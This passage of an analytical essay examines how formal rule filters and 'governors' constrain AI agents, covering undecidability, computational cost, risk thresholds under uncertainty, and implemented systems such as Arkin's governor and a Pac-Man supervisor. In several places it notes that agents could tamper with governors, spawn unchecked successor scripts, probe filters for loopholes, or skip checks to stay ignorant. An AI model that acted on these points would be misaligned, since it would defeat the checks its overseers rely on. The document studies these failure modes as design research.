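However, even a very large penalty differs from a filter when the planner looks ahead. Suppose the planner predicts that deleting one customer's records without approval tonight will avoid two such deletions tomorrow. With a penalty of 1,001 for each violation, it loses 1,001 by breaking the rule tonight and 2,002 by waiting, so it breaks the rule tonight. A filter forbids tonight's deletion whatever the planner predicts about tomorrow. A penalty suits a company that only wants as few violations as possible, but a company that doesn't want its agent to break rules because of the agent's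 own forecasts needs a filter.

### Checking the whole agent in advance

Jilk argues that no general procedure can establish, before a company switches an agent on, that the planner will never choose a forbidden action. If the company could establish this, it wouldn't need a filter.

In Jilk's model, the rule set G is a set of good histories, and an agent's *policy* P is a function that takes the history so far and returns the next action. P is compliant if, after every good history, the action it chooses leads to another good history whatever percept follows. Jilk proves that if G is viable and *non-trivial*, meaning some histories are good and others are bad, no program can determine for every agent whether its policy is compliant.

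The proof depends on a 1953 result called *Rice's theorem*. A function is computable if some program can calculate it. Rice proved that if at least one computable function has a certain property and at least one lacks it, no program can determine, for every program, whether the function it computes has the property. Jilk applies this to compliance in four steps.

1. An agent's policy is a function that a program computes.
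2. The rule set is viable, so a good action is available after every good history. A policy that always chooses one is compliant.
3. The rule set is non-trivial, so there is a bad history. If we remove cycles from its end, we eventually reach a good history, because the empty history is good. The action that came next could therefore lead to a bad history, and a policy that takes it at that point isn't compliant.
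4. Some policies are compliant and others aren't, so by Rice's theorem no program can always tell which are which.

Step 3 is sound, because the non-compliant policy can choose the same action after every history except one, and a very short program can compute that policy. The problem is in step 2. Even if the rule set is viable in the stronger sense, this step shows only that a compliant policy exists as a mathematical function, not that any program can compute it.

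The standard proof of Rice's theorem, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, shows why this matters. It relies on the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program M will ever finish on a given input w. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose an agent first runs M on w and then, if M finishes, follows a compliant policy q. The agent is compliant if M finishes, but otherwise it never acts and so isn't compliant. A program that could verify every agent would therefore solve the halting problem. But building this agent requires q to be computable.

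Jilk's assumptions don't guarantee that any program can comply with the rules. Suppose the programs that need no input are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the rules require an agent to output 1 in cycle k if program k eventually finishes and 0 if it never does. In every cycle one action is good and the other is bad, whatever the percept, so the rule set is viable and non-trivial. But no program can comply, because we could then solve the halting problem by running the agent for k cycles and reading its last action to find out whether program k finishes. A procedure that answers "not compliant" for every agent is therefore always right, so verification is easy and the theorem is false as Jilk states it.

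It becomes true if we add three assumptions:

- A program can determine whether any given history is good, which makes the rule set *decidable*.
- There are finitely many possible actions and percepts.
- The rule set is viable in the stronger sense, so after every good history some action is good for every percept.

A program can then find a compliant action by extending the history with each pair of an action and a percept, testing whether the result is good, and choosing the first action that passes for every percept. With 5 actions and 1,000 percepts, this takes at most 5,000 tests. A compliant policy is therefore computable, and the rest of Jilk's proof works. The storage agent's two rules satisfy these assumptions if its messages have a maximum length, because it can always ask the administrator or do nothing.

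The proof of Rice's theorem counts an agent that freezes as non-compliant because the model requires an action in every cycle. Even if freezing were treated as harmless, the same difficulty would arise for an agent that always responds. Suppose a storage agent asks the administrator a question and runs one more step of M in every cycle. If M ever finishes, the agent deletes the customer records without approval. The agent is compliant if and only if M never finishes, so verifying its compliance would again solve the halting problem.

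The theorem applies to procedures that have to work for every possible agent. Jilk accepts that people may be able to prove a particular agent compliant, but they would need a new proof after every change to its code. If the agent learns, the proof would also have to cover everything it might learn. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) also uses Rice's theorem, and concludes that an AI system's architecture should guarantee its alignment, because no test can determine afterwards whether an arbitrary model is aligned.

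These results also assume unlimited memory. A language model that reads at most 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a finite number of possible inputs, about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, so a program could test every one in principle but not in practice. An agent that can save notes and read them again later is closer to the unlimited case.

### Checking one action at a time

Jilk's alternative is a "deontological governor", a program that receives the agent's history and next proposed action, and releases the action only if it follows the rules. Otherwise the governor substitutes one that follows them, testing every possible action if necessary. The governor doesn't need to predict what the planner will do later, because it checks each action when the planner proposes it.

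It may be impossible to determine whether the storage agent that secretly runs M will ever try to delete the customer records, but a governor can let through each question to the administrator and block the deletion if the agent ever proposes it. Verifying the agent requires answering a question about infinitely many histories, whereas checking a proposed action only requires testing one history extended by that action and each possible percept. This test always finishes if the rule set is decidable and there are finitely many percepts.

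Under the same three assumptions, we can prove that an agent with a governor is compliant. The empty history is good. If the history so far is good, the governor releases only an action that keeps it good whatever percept follows, so the next history is good too. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it remains valid when the planner learns or the company replaces it. However, the governor must limit how long it waits for the planner, and choose an action itself when the time runs out. Otherwise, a planner that never responds could make the agent miss the 23:00 backup.

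Unlike the filter in Baum and colleagues, a governor works after the planner. The two arrangements lead to equally useful actions if the planner proposes its next-best action after each refusal. A governor is more practical when there are too many possible actions to list. For example, there are more than 10¹⁹⁷ possible commands of 100 characters. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes an architecture with components on both sides of the planner. A moral module determines which broad types of action are permissible, and the planner then chooses specific actions. A guard checks that these actions belong to a permitted type, blocks any that don't, and can then request another decision or propose an alternative.

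Undecidability returns when the proposed action is to create another agent. Suppose the storage agent writes a script and schedules it to run every night. Scheduling the script is a single action, but if the rules permit it only when the script will never break them, the governor has to verify an arbitrary program. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to use the same governor, which would then check the script's actions too. This limits what the agent can create, because successors must have the same kinds of input and output. Jilk also doubts that a program could always tell whether an action installs the governor. A company could avoid the problem by letting the agent schedule only scripts from an approved list.

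The rules must also forbid the agent from tampering with the governor, because an agent permitted to edit the governor's code could remove the check with a single action. *Deontology and Tool AI* likewise proposes a commandment against the AI altering its own moral system, and suggests keeping that system in a separate hardware module.

### What a check costs

A check that always finishes may still take too long to be useful. The simplest method is to test each of n candidate actions against each of p rules, which takes n × p tests. The storage agent has five candidates and two rules, so it needs ten tests. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) compares this with choosing the best combination of actions. Four actions have 15 combinations, or 64 if their order matters. Ten actions have 1,023 combinations, or 9,864,100 if their order matters. A filter that judges single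 actions can therefore be much faster than the planner.

Looking up verdicts in a table that a programmer had filled in beforehand would be faster still, because each lookup would take the same short time however many rules there were. But the table would need an entry for every combination of facts, which is impractical for more than a few dozen facts.

The computation required also depends on whether the program evaluates a rule in one known situation or has to prove what follows in all situations. In modal logics, which include standard deontic logic, checking whether a formula is true in a given state of a given model takes time proportional to the size of the problem. Checking whether it is true in every state of every model is PSPACE-complete for several of these logics, which makes it as hard as planning in the worst case. A filter that only applies the rules to known facts therefore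 runs quickly, but one that has to derive new obligations from the rules may not.

Stenseke also reports results for several logics that researchers use to reason about norms. "Satisfiability" here means determining whether a formula can be true.

| Logic | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic logic, in a restricted version by Governatori and colleagues | tractable |
| Input/output logic | NP-hard or co-NP-hard |
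| Propositional dynamic logic, satisfiability | EXPTIME-complete (the time needed can grow exponentially) |
| A fragment of "seeing to it that" logic, satisfiability | undecidable |

The tractable logic can calculate both weak and strong permissions, but it allows only simple sentences and their negations inside the operators. A company therefore couldn't use it to write a permission to do one thing "or" another, though this restriction also avoids Ross's paradox. For rules as simple as the storage agent's, the restriction is minor compared with the benefit of fast verdicts.

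Checking a rule set can be harder than applying it. Stenseke gives the example of checking whether an agent will always have some action that violates no obligation, whatever facts it observes. This may be intractable in the worst case, but a company can run the check overnight before it installs the rules, whereas the filter has to return its verdicts while the agent waits.

These are worst-case results, so a particular rule set may be much easier to check. They also leave out the computation needed to recognise the situation. Stenseke points out that a rule of the form "if X, do Y" is quick to apply only if the agent can already tell that X is true.

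### One stage or two

Separating the rules from the planner makes the rules easier to read, test and change. If the company wants Rule 2 to apply until 18:00, an administrator can change one number. The company's lawyers can then run the new filter on 10,000 past actions and look for verdicts they disagree with, without running the planner. If a programmer had instead used penalties or examples to train the planner to follow Rule 2, the company would have to retrain it and then test whether its other behaviour had changed.

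People can also correct the rules while the agent is in use. In the GRACE architecture, a human overseer or expert committee comments on particular cases and gives reasons, and the moral module updates its rules accordingly, without requiring changes to the planner. But the separation isn't complete, because the rules refer to the agent's inputs and actions. Jilk notes that new sensors or new ways of acting would require changes to the rules.

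Baum and colleagues nevertheless prefer to combine the two stages for many applications. Their filter needs the priority of each request as an input, but the hospital hides this from the robot so that patients can't exaggerate to get faster service. In the combined version, each option has a score for the strength of the moral reasons in its favour, and the agent chooses the option with the highest sum of moral score and expected utility.

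They give two arguments for this. One is that a filter can exaggerate tiny differences. Suppose two options have moral scores of 18 and 17.99, and the second is far more useful. A filter that permits only the highest-scoring option would remove it. This is a good objection to that filter, but a filter that permitted every option scoring at least 15 would keep both. An option scoring 14.99 would just miss the limit, but ordinary rules have sharp limits too. Rule 2, for example, forbids compressing archives at 16:59 and allows it at 17:01.

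Their other argument is that moral and practical reasons both push an agent towards some options, so the agent should add them like physical forces. In their example, one option has a moral score of 18 and a utility of 3, and another scores 10 on both. The sums are 21 and 20, so the agent chooses the option with the stronger moral reasons. But the result depends on the units. If the designer measured utility in units a tenth of the size, the utilities would be 30 and 100 and the sums would be 48 and 110, so the agent would choose the other option. The designer therefore has to decide how much utility counts as much as one point of moral score, which is the same problem as choosing the size of a penalty.

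The combined version also gives up the guarantee. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could verify that their robot would always try to save a life, because less important but more likely tasks could outweigh an unlikely emergency. They claim only that the robot could always justify what it did. For dangerous systems such as autonomous weapons or automated trading, they accept that the filter should completely override usefulness, even if the system sometimes has to stop.

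A better reason for connecting the two stages is that a planner without information about the rules will plan badly. At 16:00, asking the data officer for approval frees no space, so a planner given only the currently permitted actions has no reason to request it. A planner that can work out that approval would make the 120 GB deletion permissible at 20:00 will request it immediately. The stages can stay separate if the planner queries the filter about hypothetical future actions and the filter still checks every real action before the agent performs it. However, a planner can use the same queries to search for harmful actions that the rules fail to forbid.

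## Permission when the facts are uncertain

So far, every permission function has received the correct context. Rule 1 requires the data officer's approval for deleting the old customer records. Suppose it is 20:00 and the approval register contains this approval, but someone may have forged it. The storage agent may delete the records if the approval is genuine, but not if it is forged.

### Two senses of "permissible"

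An action is permissible *relative to the facts* if the rules allow it in the agent's actual situation. It is permissible *relative to the evidence* if the agent's information justifies treating it as allowed. Suppose the rules forbid deleting records without authorization, and the agent receives a flawlessly forged authorization. Deleting the records is then impermissible relative to the facts but may well be permissible relative to the evidence.

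Both verdicts have a use. An auditor who discovers the forgery a week later needs the fact-relative verdict, because the company has lost records that Rule 1 protected. But the agent can't act on that verdict at 20:00. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, points out that people can't use a standard that depends on facts they don't have. Baum and colleagues' principles are also fact-relative, since they determine what a robot ought to do regardless of its information. Their deontic filter therefore requires complete knowledge of the state of the world, and sometimes of the action's outcome.

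An evidence-relative verdict can start from the risk of breaking a rule. If e is the agent's evidence and Pr(c | e) is the probability that the real context is c, then

risk(a) = Σ_c Pr(c | e) · (1 − Perm_R(a, t, c, g))

The risk of an action is the total probability of the contexts in which the rules forbid it. If 4% of approvals like this one are forgeries and nothing else is in doubt, the risk of deleting the records is 0.04. Rule 1 doesn't cover whether a risk of 0.04 is acceptable, so the company needs a further principle for deciding when a risk makes an action impermissible.

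### No risk at all

The strictest principle forbids any action whose risk is above zero. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that almost any action has some chance of being of almost any forbidden kind. For example, whatever you do today, you might be breaking a promise you have forgotten. Under this principle, the storage agent could only ask or do nothing. One of the temporary files might contain a misplaced customer record, and the clock might be wrong, so that compressing archives at "20:00" would break the ban on altering files before 17:00. If the company also required a backup at 23:00, even doing nothing would be risky, because the clock might be wrong.

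The most lenient principle forbids an action only if it is certain to break a rule. The agent could then act on an approval that was 99.9% likely to be a forgery, and since hardly anything is certain, the prohibition would almost never apply.

Huemer argues that applying the strict principle only to what an agent intends doesn't remove the problem of uncertainty. An agent may know its intentions for certain, as when a pilot who bombs a military target is sure that he doesn't intend to kill civilians. But if the pilot does intend to harm particular people, he still has to judge whether they are innocent. The storage agent is in a similar position, because it certainly intends to delete these records and is unsure only about the approval.

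### A limit on risk

A *threshold view* forbids an action, whatever its benefits, if its risk is above some limit. Below the limit, the planner can weigh the benefits as usual. With a limit of 5%, the storage agent may delete the records if the chance of forgery is 4%, but not if it is 6%, however much space that would free.

Critics ask why an action should be acceptable at 5% and absolutely forbidden at 5.1%. Tarsney derives a limit from *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Choosing a dominated option seems irrational.

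In Tarsney's example, you have tickets for a game this afternoon, but there is a 50% chance that you promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. The game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad.

| Value of the outcome | Chance of at least this value if you paint | Chance of at least this value if you go to the game |
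|---|---|---|
| −∞ (broken promise) | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +∞ (kept promise) | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is at least as good as the game in every row and better in two, so it dominates. If the chance of a promise is 49%, painting no longer dominates, because the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has a 49% chance.

This gives the limit a justification, but 50% is far too high for most rules. It would let the storage agent act on an approval that was 49% likely to be a forgery. Tarsney accepts that the figure looks implausible for a judge who might punish an innocent person, and allows for stricter principles. A company would probably set its limit by comparing the harm of wrongful deletions with the harm of refusing genuine approvals. That is also a trade-off, but people make it once, in advance, and the planner can't change it when the server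 fills up.

### The two skiers

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a more technical objection to thresholds. As Tarsney presents their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Your moral theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who is a threat by accident. You don't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

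Suppose the limit is 5% and each skier, independently of the other, has a 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784

or 7.84%, so shooting both is impermissible. The storage agent would face the same problem with two customers' records and a separate approval for each. With 17 approvals, the chance of at least one forgery passes 50%. This assumes that the forgeries are independent. If a single intruder forged either all the approvals or none, the chance stays at 4% however many records the agent deletes.

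One reply is to apply the limit to a whole course of action. After a first deletion with a risk of 4%, the agent could then accept a further risk of only about 1.04%. Huemer tests this reply on courts that convict people only if the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit, which is 0.005% here. Over millions of trials, these courts would still be almost certain to punish somebody innocent. If each conviction carried a risk of exactly 0.005%, the combined risk would pass 5% at the 1,026th conviction.

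It is also unclear whose risks should count. If juries had to include the risks that other juries had taken, the standard of proof would rise with every trial. If they included only their own, two defendants with identical evidence against them could face different standards. A company that runs several copies of the storage agent faces the same choice. If each copy had its own risk limit, the company could get around the limit by starting more copies. If the copies shared a limit, one copy could use it all up. A shared limit that resets every month might be good enough for a company that only wants violations to be rare, but not for anyone who thinks each violation is absolutely forbidden.

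Another reply sets the limit separately for each person who might suffer the wrong. Shooting both skiers is then permissible, because neither faces a risk above 4%. Huemer's counterexample uses a limit of 10%. A soldier can end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can also end it by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The 10% limit forbids the shooting but permits destroying a city, because each inhabitant faces a risk of only 10%. Likewise, a 5% limit per customer would let the storage agent pick one customer in twenty at random and delete that customer's records without approval.

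Tarsney replies that the limit applies only to single choices, so two shots that are each permissible are also permissible together. Even if you could hit both skiers with one bullet, Tarsney would count two choices, provided you could also have shot either skier alone. But if the bullet must hit both or neither, there is only one choice, and its 7.84% risk makes it impermissible. Whether you may kill both skiers therefore depends on whether you could have killed just one, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive. For software, the verdict would depend on how the tools are designed. The agent would be allowed to delete two customers' folders if it had a command for deleting single folders, but not if its only command deleted both at once.

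### Weighing rules by probability

Baum and colleagues do without a limit in the combined version of their method, which adds a moral score to each option's expected utility. To calculate the moral score, the hospital robot considers every state the world might be in. For each state and each principle that applies there, every option that the principle permits receives

probability of the state × importance of the principle

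An option's moral score is the sum of these amounts.

To apply this to the storage agent, suppose Rule 1 has an importance of 900. Another rule, with an importance of 100, requires the agent to carry out any deletion that the data officer has approved. If p is the chance of forgery and each gigabyte freed is worth one unit of utility, the totals for the two best options are

- compress archives: 900p + 60
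- delete customer records: 100(1 − p) + size of the records in GB

The agent deletes the records if the second total is larger, which gives the following results.

| Size of the records | The agent deletes them if the chance of forgery is |
|---|---|
| 120 GB | below 16% |
| 500 GB | below 54% |
| 1,000 GB | anything short of certainty |

Under this method, the size of the records determines how much evidence of forgery the agent can disregard, whereas under a filter it did not affect the verdict. The method works like the penalties in the previous section, except that each penalty is multiplied by a probability, and it has the same weakness.

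Baum and colleagues mention that a principle could have infinite importance. That would prevent trade-offs, but even a tiny chance that the principle applied would then be decisive, so all risk would again be banned. Huemer prefers to accept the trade-offs. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an action with a finite weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight p × W, and a large W can still protect people's rights in all but extreme circumstances. This moral view is coherent, but it permits any action whose benefits are large enough.

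### Rounding small risks to zero

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) tries to keep constraints absolute without forbidding every risk. The argument for such constraints starts from people's uncertainty about the AI system. If the system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it may have calculated correctly, but it is far more likely to have the wrong goals. Prohibiting such actions should therefore improve its behaviour.

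In Barrington's model, each outcome has a value and a separate *deontic weight*, which measures how far the agent upholds or violates its duties. The agent chooses in four steps.

1. It calculates the expected deontic weight of each action.
2. It rounds each result to the nearest multiple of some number n.
3. It keeps only the actions with the highest rounded weight.
4. Among these, it chooses the action with the highest expected value, which it doesn't round.

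Suppose deleting one customer's records without approval has a weight of −1, and n is 0.1.

| Deletion | Chance of forgery | Expected weight | Rounded weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's records | 4% | −0.04 | 0 |
| One customer's records | 6% | −0.06 | −0.1 |
| 1,000 customers' records, with one approval | 4% | −40 | −40 |

If compressing archives has a weight of 0, the agent may consider only the deletion in the top row. A 5% limit on probability would also allow the deletion of 1,000 customers' records. Barrington rounds the expected weight instead of the probability so that the agent considers how serious a violation would be.

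The model also gives sensible results when every option is risky. If one option has a 31% risk of violating a duty and another has a 32% risk, both round to −0.3, and the agent can choose the more useful one. A rule that always required the smaller risk would make the agent give up any benefit, however large, to avoid one percentage point of risk.

Barrington proves that such an agent doesn't maximise expected value, because it can violate the *Sure Thing Principle*. Under this principle, from the statistician Leonard Savage, if you ought to do something given that some claim E is true, and also given that E is false, then you ought to do it. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber comes up, pulling the trigger kills Amber, but not pulling it leads to many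 other deaths. If an empty chamber comes up, pulling the trigger only frightens her.

If a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, Ronnie ought to pull the trigger for the sake of the many lives. But if he knew that the loaded chamber had come up, his duty not to kill would forbid it, and if he knew that the chamber was empty, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. Barrington defends this result on the grounds that Ronnie's uncertainty makes the risk too small for the duty to apply, while the possible benefit still counts. Barrington answers the charge that such an agent is irrational for accepting worse outcomes by arguing that an absolutist doesn't judge actions only by their outcomes.

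However, an agent of this kind can benefit from staying ignorant. If there is a 4% chance that the approval is forged, the storage agent can delete the records immediately and free 120 GB. If it calls the data officer first, it will free 120 GB in 96% of cases and 60 GB in the rest, an average of 117.6 GB, so a planner that counts only gigabytes will skip the call. Barrington's model reduces this problem, because violations should normally lower an action's value as well as its deontic weight. Requiring the agent to check an approval whenever it can is more reliable, and an ordinary 5% limit needs the same rule.

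Splitting up a risk is a problem here too, because someone could replace one act that is certain to kill with a series of acts that each have a small chance of killing, and each of those chances might round to zero. Barrington suggests making n smaller once the agent has taken some risk. This in effect limits the whole course of action, so Huemer's objection about the courts applies to it.

Barrington suggests building such a system by training a "maximizer" that proposes actions and a "vetoer" that blocks those with unacceptable risks. The maximizer should learn not to propose actions that the vetoer will block. But it could also learn to propose dangerous actions whose risks the vetoer underestimates. Barrington expects an absolutist system to look for loopholes in its duties.

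### Hypothetical retrospection

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues turn a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson into software in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023). The agent imagines each possible outcome of each action and asks whether, looking back, it could still defend its choice. Suppose you can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. You can defend tossing the coin even if you lose, because you had a good chance of something much better than an apple. If you take the apple, you can't defend having passed up that chance.

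The software receives a list of the possible outcomes of each action, with their probabilities. For every moral principle, it compares each outcome of one action with each outcome of the others. An outcome is open to criticism if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Did it violate a principle that an outcome of the other action didn't violate?
- Was this action more likely than the other to violate that principle?

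An action is permissible if all of its outcomes are defensible. If no action meets this condition, the software chooses the one whose defensible outcomes have the highest total probability.

The worked example is a university library system. A student logs on the night before a test, and the system detects that all the other students have borrowed a particular book. It can recommend the book, which uses the other students' data, or ignore the pattern. If it recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student will use it. The student's chance of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without it, so a recommendation raises the chance from 30% to 54%. Recommending the book also carries a 5% risk that the other students will find out.

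| Values | Expected value of recommending | Expected value of ignoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Passing 1, others find out −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Passing 1, others find out −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | ignore |

In all three cases the software chooses the action with the higher expected value. It will always do so when there is a single scale of value, unless the actions tie, because the agent can answer any criticism of that action by pointing out that its expected value is higher. The advantage over a simple calculation is that the software produces an objection and a reply for people to examine.

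Kolker and colleagues then return to the values in the top row and add a rule against misusing the other students' data. Recommending the book always breaks this rule, so it never has a defensible outcome. Ignoring the book is open to criticism only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. The probability of a defensible outcome is therefore 0.3 for ignoring the book and 0 for recommending it, so the software ignores the book.

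The rule prevails here because breaking it is certain, while the student may pass even without the book. In the forgery case, deleting the records might not break the rule, but compressing archives certainly frees less space than deleting the records. Compression is therefore always open to criticism, while deletion is open to criticism only if the approval is forged. Even if the chance of forgery is 99%, deletion has a 1% chance of being defensible and compression has none, so the agent deletes the records. Kolker and colleagues allow a designer to give one moral theory precedence over another. Putting Rule 1 first would protect the records, but then the smallest difference in risk would decide between two actions, which is almost as strict as banning all risk.

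A company may also have no statistics on forged approvals. The library software accepts verbal estimates as well as numbers. It converts them using a scale from a study of intelligence reports, and on that scale "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5 percentage points. If the approval is "almost certainly not" a forgery, the risk is between 2% and 12%. With a limit of 5%, that range is too wide for a verdict, so the storage agent would have to call the data officer.

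## Systems that judge actions by formal rules

Since 2006, researchers have built programs that use explicit rules to judge the actions of hospital robots, weapons, game characters and payment software. In most of them, one component applies the rules while another pursues the goal, as with the filter and governor described earlier. The earliest example checked whole rule sets instead of single actions.

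### Two robots in a hospital

In 2006 Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello suggested writing robots' ethical codes in deontic logic and checking them with a theorem prover, a program for constructing logical proofs. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes an example from that proposal, in which two robots look after two patients. One patient depends on life support, which the first robot can end, and his organs could save five other people. The other patient needs very expensive pain medication, which the second robot can delay to save money. The prover, Athena, works out what follows from each candidate code, which helps people decide which one to install. If a robot's reasoning fails during operation, the robot should stop and ask a human.

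Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, automated this example using standard deontic logic. They compared four codes.

| Code | Requirements |
|---|---|
| J | Robot 1 must end the life support |
| J* | Robot 1 must end the life support, and robot 2 must delay the medication |
| O | Robot 2 must not delay the medication |
| O* | Robot 2 must not delay the medication, and robot 1 must not end the life support |

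They also entered a value for each combination of actions, with the worst outcome if both robots act and the best if neither does. To test a code, the prover assumes that the code is in force and that some ideal world lacks the best outcome. If these assumptions contradict each other, the code guarantees the best outcome. Only O* passed this test. Code O failed because it leaves robot 1 free to end the life support. A prover called Hyper took 0.048 seconds to complete the proof about O*, or about 2.6 seconds including translation into its own format.

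The result is unsurprising, since the programmers had labelled "neither robot acts" as the best outcome and O* is the only code that forbids both actions. The method would be more useful for a rule set too large for anyone to see its consequences. The guarantee also holds only in ideal worlds, where the robots obey, so a hospital would still need a way to stop a robot that disobeyed.

Furbach and colleagues use the same prover to find redundant rules. They replace a rule with its negation, and if the prover finds a contradiction with the other rules, the original rule is redundant. Suppose the company adds a rule that the storage agent may not compress archives between 12:00 and 13:00. Rule 2 already forbids this from 09:00 to 17:00, so the negation of the new rule contradicts Rule 2, and the company could delete the new rule without changing any verdict.

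### Arkin's ethical governor

According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018), researchers generally credit Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech with the first machine that reasoned explicitly about ethics. The group's "ethical governor" was a separate module for autonomous weapons. It intercepted commands from the targeting system and, if a command involved lethal force, processed it in three steps.

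1. It collected evidence about the situation and expressed it in logical form.
2. It compared the command with prohibitions and obligations based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the command violated a prohibition or left an obligation unfulfilled, the governor vetoed it.
3. If the command passed, the governor looked for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

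The second step is a permission function. The third is a small planner, so the governor did some planning that a strict separation would leave to the rest of the system.

Arkin's group described accurate target identification "despite the fog of war" as a major assumption. The scenarios in their case studies supplied the targets' identities, so the studies tested whether the governor applied the rules correctly to known facts, but not whether it could tell a soldier from a civilian.

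Shim and Arkin later adapted the design to conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease weakens control of the face, so caregivers can miss a patient's non-verbal cues. The new governor detects signs of trouble, such as raised voices. It has no underlying robot to restrain, so it uses its rules to choose a remark or gesture of its own in response.

### The consequence engine

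Alan Winfield's robot, mentioned earlier as an explicit ethical agent, simulates each possible action before choosing one. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) describe how the robot was tested and present a second version whose behaviour they could partly prove correct.

In the original experiments, a small wheeled robot had to reach a target without falling into a hole. Other robots played humans walking towards the hole. The first robot could save a "human" by moving towards it, because the human would then swerve to avoid a collision. With one human, the rescue always succeeded. With two, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The outcome depended on noise and on which human set off first.

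The second version filters actions by predicted harm. Suppose the harm is 0 for no injury, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. The engine first keeps the actions with the least total harm to humans. Among these, it keeps the actions with the least harm to the robot. The planner then chooses the remaining action that brings the robot closest to its target.

| Action | Harm to humans | Harm to the robot |
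|---|---|---|
| Bump into a person | 4 | 4 |
| Drive into the hole | 0 | 10 |

If these are the only options, the engine keeps the second and the robot destroys itself to avoid a minor bump. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language can't express an exception for such cases. The engine always keeps at least one action, however harmful, so it ranks actions instead of classifying them. When every action is equally safe for everyone, it permits them all and leaves the choice to the planner.

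To verify the program, they used *model checking*, which examines every possible run of a system. They replaced the physical robots with a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved two things:

- The robot always reaches its target.
- If the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the human doesn't fall into the hole.

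It couldn't prove that no human ever falls, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the human. One human never fell, but the other fell with a probability of 0.71875, even though the robot obeyed its rules at every step. When the robot made its first move, nobody was in danger yet, so the engine allowed it to go to the far corner, the safe square nearest its target. From there it couldn't reach the second human in time. Dennis and colleagues note that the engine simulates only one action at a time, so it can't detect that an action will leave only bad options.

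They also verified the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. In every case, the engine chose an action that would drop a human into the hole only if all the other actions would too. This proof holds in any environment, but it covers only predicted outcomes, so the engine could still cause harm if a prediction is wrong.

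Dennis and Fisher describe a related system for unmanned aircraft, called ETHAN. A planner supplies plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people", and ETHAN chooses the plan with the least serious violations. Model checking proved that ETHAN selects a plan that violates a principle only when the alternatives are worse. The proof likewise holds only if the planner has labelled the plans correctly.

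### A supervisor for game-playing agents

Many agents learn what to do by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Such an agent will break a rule whenever doing so increases its reward, unless something prevents it. In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a "normative supervisor", which filters the actions of an agent that has already learned its task, before each move.

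1. It translates the current state into a list of facts, such as the positions of nearby objects.
2. It combines these facts with the norms to form a theory in defeasible deontic logic. It adds the constraint that the agent can take only one action at a time, so that an obligation to take one action forbids all the others.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which actions are forbidden, in time proportional to the size of the theory.
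4. The agent chooses the best of the remaining actions. If none remain, the supervisor scores the actions by how much of the rule set they violate and recommends those with the smallest violations.

The last step gives the agent an answer at a dead end. The supervisor also needs no model of how the world will change, because it evaluates only the current state and the available actions.

They tested it on Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", Pac-Man can also eat the ghosts for extra points. The supervisor enforces a "vegan" rule against eating ghosts, which conflicts with the goal because following it means giving up those points.

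Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, replaced the simple ban with more abstract norms. Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Under further norms, moving into a frightened ghost's square counts as eating it. The prover uses these norms to work out whether a movement is a violation, so programmers don't have to label each movement as benevolent or not. But people still have to write every norm, including the doubtful one that treats a ghost as a person.

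In a larger maze with a blue ghost and an orange ghost, the rule covered both. An agent without a supervisor ate 1,669 ghosts in 1,000 games, while the same kind of agent with the supervisor ate 43. The supervised agent still won about 91% of its games, but its average score was 1,216, down from 1,546 without the supervisor. If a ghost is worth 200 points here, as it is in Neufeld's smaller maze, the uneaten ghosts account for almost all of that difference.

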